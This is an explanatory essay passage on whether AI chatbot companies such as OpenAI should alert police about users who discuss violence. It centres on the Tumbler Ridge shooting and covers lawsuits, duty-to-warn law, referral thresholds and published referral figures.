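The harm false alarms cause is a reason to refer few people. The pressure to refer more comes mainly from one case in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI banned a user there over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

### What happened in Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, the user described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged her account, and human reviewers read the conversations. About a dozen employees then discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI closed the account. After the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global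 policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" at the time.

The user opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and a teacher before killing herself. Around two dozen other people were injured, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

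The police already knew her. Officers had gone to the home several times after mental health calls and had sometimes taken her to hospital under the Mental Health Act, DW reported. A couple of years earlier, they had also seized guns from the home but returned them after a successful court petition, according to Global News (2026). Police had never before held the two guns they believe she used in the attack.

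British Columbia says in its lawsuit against OpenAI that one telephone call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) "could have prevented the tragedy". A call might have done so, because OpenAI knew about the talk of gun violence, the police knew about the hospital visits and the guns, and these facts are more alarming together. But the police would also have needed a useful way to act on the information, and the effect would have had to last eight months. They had already tried hospital assessments and a gun seizure. If the two guns weren't in the home that summer, a second seizure would have missed them.

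The public also cannot judge how alarming the conversations were. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat records (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company says it did share the second account with the police.

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

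### What the lawsuits allege

The families of seven people killed or injured in the attack sued OpenAI and Altman in April. Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). British Columbia announced in July that it would sue too, and said on 21 September that it had filed in California.

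The main dispute is about how OpenAI reached its decision in June 2025. The September complaints claim that its leaders vetoed a referral to protect the company's reputation, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). The complaints blame Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, whose team handles public relations. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded on OpenAI's behalf.

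| Question | The plaintiffs allege | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| What did reviewers conclude? | The user posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people | The company did not identify credible and imminent planning |
| Did they recommend a referral? | Yes, to the RCMP | Kwon's published remarks don't address this |
| Who made the decision? | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Lehane was not involved, and the investigators report to Kwon |
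| Why? | To protect the company's image | Politics and public relations played no part |

No court had tested these allegations when the province sued. But both sides agree that people at OpenAI read the conversations, considered telling the police and chose not to. Lehane's role bears on who is to blame, but not on whether a company should report such a user.

In September OpenAI asked the court in California to dismiss dozens of the victims' suits. It argued that courts in British Columbia should hear them because they concern the province's policing, mental health care, gun rules and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Sharma responds that it was in the United States that OpenAI decided not to report the user. This argument about where to hold the trial doesn't settle whether OpenAI had a duty to call anyone.

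### "Imminent and credible" risk

OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A risk is credible if there is good reason to think the user may really harm someone, and imminent if the harm may happen soon. Investigators assess the overall risk with what the company calls structured criteria, which its public statement doesn't list.

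OpenAI has changed how it applies this threshold. Its criteria now allow for a user who is dangerous but hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police.

This is a sensible change, because people leave much of what they do offline out of their chats. Martin, the invented technician, could write about hurting the director for weeks without mentioning a weapon or a day. A reviewer who required all three details would have to wait until he wrote about Friday, and perhaps longer. But the change also means reviewers act on less evidence, and even full details can mislead. The Brazilian farmer named a victim, a date and a means, and it is still unclear whether he meant any of it.

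O'Leary's letter dates the work on the new criteria to several months earlier, which suggests that OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have led OpenAI to tell the police about this user in time for them to act. A company that lowers its threshold should review its recent bans for violence if it still has the conversations.

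Imminence is a harder problem. The attack came eight months after the account was flagged in June 2025, so it was probably not imminent then in any ordinary sense. Attackers often plan for months, so a company that waits for imminence will stay silent through most of the time in which someone could intervene. OpenAI says it would refer the account to the police today, so it must now interpret "imminent" quite loosely.

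It would be clearer if the company told someone whenever a threat is credible, and chose whom to tell and how fast based on how soon the attack might come. If Martin seems to mean it but hasn't set a date, someone trained in threat assessment could look into it within the week. If he says he'll attack on Friday, the company needs to tell the police that same night.

### Other companies' thresholds

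Anthropic reported two conversations with its chatbot Claude to the police within six weeks in 2026, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). Brinsa, a commentator who runs a website about chatbot failures, writes that the company has published no threshold for either referral. One of the users had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Any company would call the police about a threat to its own staff, so that case is little help in judging when Anthropic would report threats against people outside the company.

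Under its long-standing policy on government requests for data, Google may give information to an agency if it reasonably believes this can prevent death or serious physical harm. The policy lists school shootings among its examples. It permits a referral, but Gemini's users can't learn from it what would lead to one. In the lawsuit over the Florida man who killed himself, his father alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and that the company never restricted it. "Sensitive content" could mean anything from romance to knives, so the number is hard to interpret. But if it is accurate, it raises the question of whether any person read the flags.

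OpenAI has therefore given the public more to criticise than Anthropic or Google has. A user of Claude or Gemini would find it harder to tell whether the company had followed its own rule.

### What the law asks of therapists

The usual legal model for a duty to warn comes from psychotherapy. In 1969 a patient at a University of California hospital told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who briefly detained the patient but released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her.

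Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect others once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim. California therapists can now meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. According to legal scholar Anat Lior's *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), 29 states impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 allow therapists to disclose threats but don't require it, and four recognise no duty.

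In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards used differences in when states adopted duty-to-warn laws for therapists to estimate that a mandatory duty increased homicides by 5 percent. Patients may have stopped telling therapists about violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided patients who seemed dangerous.

An effect that large is hard to believe, because people in therapy commit only a small share of homicides. States also adopted the laws while homicide rates were changing for many other reasons, which a statistical model can't fully account for. But the study casts doubt on the assumption that a duty to warn must save lives, since a therapist might have helped some of the people the duty frightens into silence.

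Therapists have clinical training, see perhaps dozens of patients, and can ask a patient what he meant. A chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users, and its reviewers judge them from text. These differences suggest that a company should have a weaker duty to warn than a therapist. Another difference suggests a stronger duty, because a company that bans a user and tells no one gives up its only contact with him, whereas a therapist who decides not to warn anyone can still see the patient next week.

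### The argument for a duty to warn

The case for giving AI companies a duty like the one in *Tarasoff* has four premises:

1. The company knows that a user may be about to hurt someone.
2. The danger is serious.
3. A warning would help to prevent the harm.
4. The cost of warning is bearable.

A company may store everything Martin writes, but nobody there knows about it until software flags a message and a person reads it. In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior therefore proposes a narrow duty to report that applies only after both have happened. By OpenAI's own account, both happened in the Tumbler Ridge case.

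Under this rule, a company can avoid the duty by monitoring conversations less closely. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness, but a company could keep monitoring and just raise the score at which its classifier flags a conversation. It could truthfully say it did so to avoid flagging novelists. A law could prevent this by setting a minimum standard for detection, but then the state would be requiring companies to search private conversations.

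The harm would plainly be serious, but its likelihood is uncertain. In the worked example, fewer than one referral in a hundred concerned a future attacker. An individual case can be much stronger than that average if a reviewer has read weeks of messages about a real person. *Tarasoff* also concerned a victim whom the patient had identified, and many violent chats identify nobody. Lior notes that later courts have disagreed about whether this matters, with some requiring only that the harm was foreseeable and others requiring a closer link to a particular victim. A chat that names a school would probably satisfy more judges than one that expresses a general hatred of teachers.

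The third premise seems the weakest. The police knew about the danger to Tarasoff and released the man anyway, and the police in Tumbler Ridge knew a good deal about the attacker. But OpenAI's referral of the Palm Beach analyst led detectives to threats that his former girlfriend had not reported. A warning probably helps most when the police haven't heard of the person and can act immediately. It can also help when they have no grounds for an arrest, because they can warn the intended victim, who may be able to stay somewhere else.

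Lior argues that the harm from reporting is easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, since confidentiality rules bind them less. That is true of the legal consequences, but it doesn't mean users lose less when a company reports them. The Lee County woman who allegedly threatened the sheriff's office said she used AI like a diary, and people may tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a therapist. If Edwards is even partly right, the main harm is that some people will stop confiding in chatbots.

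The argument for telling the police works for a small set of cases, in which a trained person has read the conversation, it concerns a real victim or place, and fiction or an unwanted thought is an unlikely explanation. A broader duty to report fails on the third and fourth premises, because the police would receive thousands of reports they couldn't use and many more people would learn to keep quiet.

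### When the victim tells the company

The California stalking suit is closer to *Tarasoff* than Tumbler Ridge is, because there was an identifiable victim and she had contacted the company herself. She alleges that OpenAI flagged and deactivated the man's account, but human reviewers restored it a day later. She also says she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse. According to her complaint, the company called it "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict the account or take any further action, Bloomberg Government reported. The man later faced charges including assault with a deadly weapon. Her claims include negligence and failure to warn.

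If this is accurate, the software was right and a person overruled it. Reviewers can dismiss true alarms, although most discussion of human review assumes that they correct false ones. A company could require a second reviewer to agree before it restores any account flagged for planned violence.

The notice matters more, because it came from someone who knew what the man was doing away from the chat. Threat assessors look for that kind of information, and a company almost never has it. Complaints can be malicious, since a stalker could report his victim to get her account closed. But a complaint is enough reason for a reviewer to reread the account, which does the user no harm if the complaint turns out to be false.

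### The law in December 2026

American law generally allows, but does not require, a company to report a dangerous user. The main federal statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts what communication and storage services may reveal about their customers' messages. One exception lets a provider give messages to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

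Whether the Act covers chatbots is debatable, because the user is writing to the provider's own software and not to another person. OpenAI (2026) applies a very similar test in its policy on government requests for user data, promising to disclose data only under valid legal process or in such an emergency.

The words "without delay" may help explain why companies refer to imminence. If the Act does apply, a company that reported Martin in March, months before he named a day, might not be covered by the exception. Lawmakers who want earlier referrals may therefore have to widen the exception as well as tell companies to act.

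Canada's federal privacy law for businesses similarly lets them disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. After the shooting, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team and warned of regulation if the company didn't change. OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use.

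State laws on chatbots mostly address the risk that users will harm themselves, rather than others. According to Hanson, nearly a dozen American states now require operators of companion chatbots to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and direct the user to a crisis service. State attorneys general generally enforce these laws, and some states, including California and Washington, also let individuals sue. As Hanson describes them, the laws would not apply if Martin told a companion chatbot only that he wanted the director to die.

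Courts may decide before legislatures do whether companies have a duty to warn. A woman has sued OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. The company has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the attacker's plans and that the law did not require it to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be much harder for OpenAI to argue that it had no way of knowing in the Tumbler Ridge suits, since people at the company had read that user's conversations.

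In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and failed to warn users of its dangers. The state's attorney general is conducting a separate criminal investigation into OpenAI over the university shooting. The civil suit is about what the company told its users, so a victory for Florida wouldn't necessarily create a duty to report users to the police.

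Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told NPR that there is no meaningful system of independent oversight. In his view, only the companies that profit from the technology examine its safety systems.

### Whom the company could tell

The police are only one of several possible recipients.

| Recipient | What they could do about Martin | Main drawback |
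|---|---|---|
| Police | Check for guns and earlier reports, visit him, warn the director | A visit can frighten or endanger him, and officers may have no grounds to act |
| Threat assessment team | Talk to his sister and former employer, and keep the case open for months | Many places have no team ready to take such a case, and it may be too slow for Friday |
| Crisis line | Talk to him tonight | He has to be willing to talk, and the counsellor may know little about violence towards others |
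| Trusted contact | His sister could go to see him | He must have chosen her beforehand, and she may make excuses for him |

A threat assessment team is best suited to a credible risk with no date. It can find out whether Martin has lost interest in everything except the director, which a company reviewer can't see and a patrol officer may not think to ask about. It could also spare many harmless people a police visit. The law is simplest if the team belongs to a public body, because the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act covers disclosure to government. The team would need money and staff to handle cases from companies, and governments would have to decide who pays.

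OpenAI announced in April that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact to be notified when the user might need support. Because the user consents in advance, this avoids most of the privacy problem. But the feature is better suited to users in despair than to users who might attack someone. A man might name his wife and later write that he wants to kill her, so a reviewer would have to check that the contact isn't the target before the company sends anything.

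These options are compatible. On the night Martin names Friday as the day of his attack, the company could call the police while the chatbot tries to persuade him to ring his sister. The police could then pass the case to a threat assessment team, because he may still be dangerous after Friday.

### A framework between 988 and 911

*Between 988 and 911*, a paper from New York University's Center on Tech Policy, proposes rules for cases that fall between the US suicide and crisis line (988) and emergency services (911). According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, the framework separates what a company does with a user from what it reports to the government.

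Companies would refer a user to the authorities if human review found a credible, specific and imminent threat of serious violence. They would have discretion over content that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and the 988 crisis line could support users who seem to be in crisis. The main requirement would be for each company covered by the rules to maintain, publish and follow a policy on escalating violent conversations. Companies would have no general duty to monitor users, but they would be accountable for carrying out their policies in good faith.

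The word "specific" makes this test stricter than the one OpenAI now uses. If the conversations in the Tumbler Ridge case did not identify a target or a time, the framework would have left the decision to the company, as it was in 2025. But OpenAI would have had a published policy to follow, and a regulator or court could have checked whether it did.

Like any duty to warn, this framework raises civil-liberties objections. The most basic is that people should be able to explore ugly thoughts in private without the state learning of them. A defender can reply that companies already scan conversations and refer users to the police, so the choice is whether they do so under published or private rules. That is a fair reply to objections about the framework, but it doesn't address objections to the scanning itself.

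Lior raises the related worry that a broad duty could push companies into surveillance on the government's behalf, possibly in breach of the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. The framework avoids some of this risk by imposing no duty to monitor. American law on child sexual abuse material offers a precedent, since it requires providers to report what they find but not to search for it. The comparison is imperfect because an illegal image is usually evidence of a crime in itself, while someone who writes about killing a director may only be upset after a bad week.

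Companies might also report too many people to protect themselves. If their legal liability depended on outcomes, every attack by an unreported user would expose them to a lawsuit, while wrong referrals would seldom have consequences for them. Judging companies by whether they followed their policy in good faith gives them less reason to over-report. But a company could then escape blame by writing a weak policy and following it, so a regulator would need some power to reject plainly inadequate policies.

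To protect privacy, a company should send the police only the relevant conversations, but it should include both sides of them. In the Palm Beach and Brazilian cases, the police received the user's messages without ChatGPT's replies, which made it harder to tell whether the chatbot had provoked him.

### The figures companies publish

In a post on 30 October 2026, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the post gave no breakdown. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company also gave no earlier figure for comparison, so readers cannot tell whether referrals rose after Tumbler Ridge. In August, 凤凰网 had described such referrals as rare.

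At that pace, OpenAI would refer about 800 people a year, or roughly one for every 1.1 million weekly users. The worked example in the discussion of false positives produced about 9,000 referrals a year, so OpenAI's threshold seems to be much higher than the example's. If one referral in 20 were right, the precision suggested there for a police visit, about 40 of the 800 people would be ones who were going to attack. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the true number is closer to four or to 400.

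OpenAI's older reports count government requests for data, so they leave out referrals, which the company starts itself. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one, according to its report for that period. It received 28 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, says OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, and Rijo reports that regular editions will begin early that year. A count of referrals alone would not be very useful, because 200 could be too many or too few. The report should also give the number of users flagged and the number reviewed, the countries involved, and the kind of violence feared. OpenAI could ask the police what they found in each case and publish the totals, including how often they found nothing. It should also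 count users who attacked someone after reviewers decided not to refer them, since the decision in Tumbler Ridge would not appear in any of the other figures.
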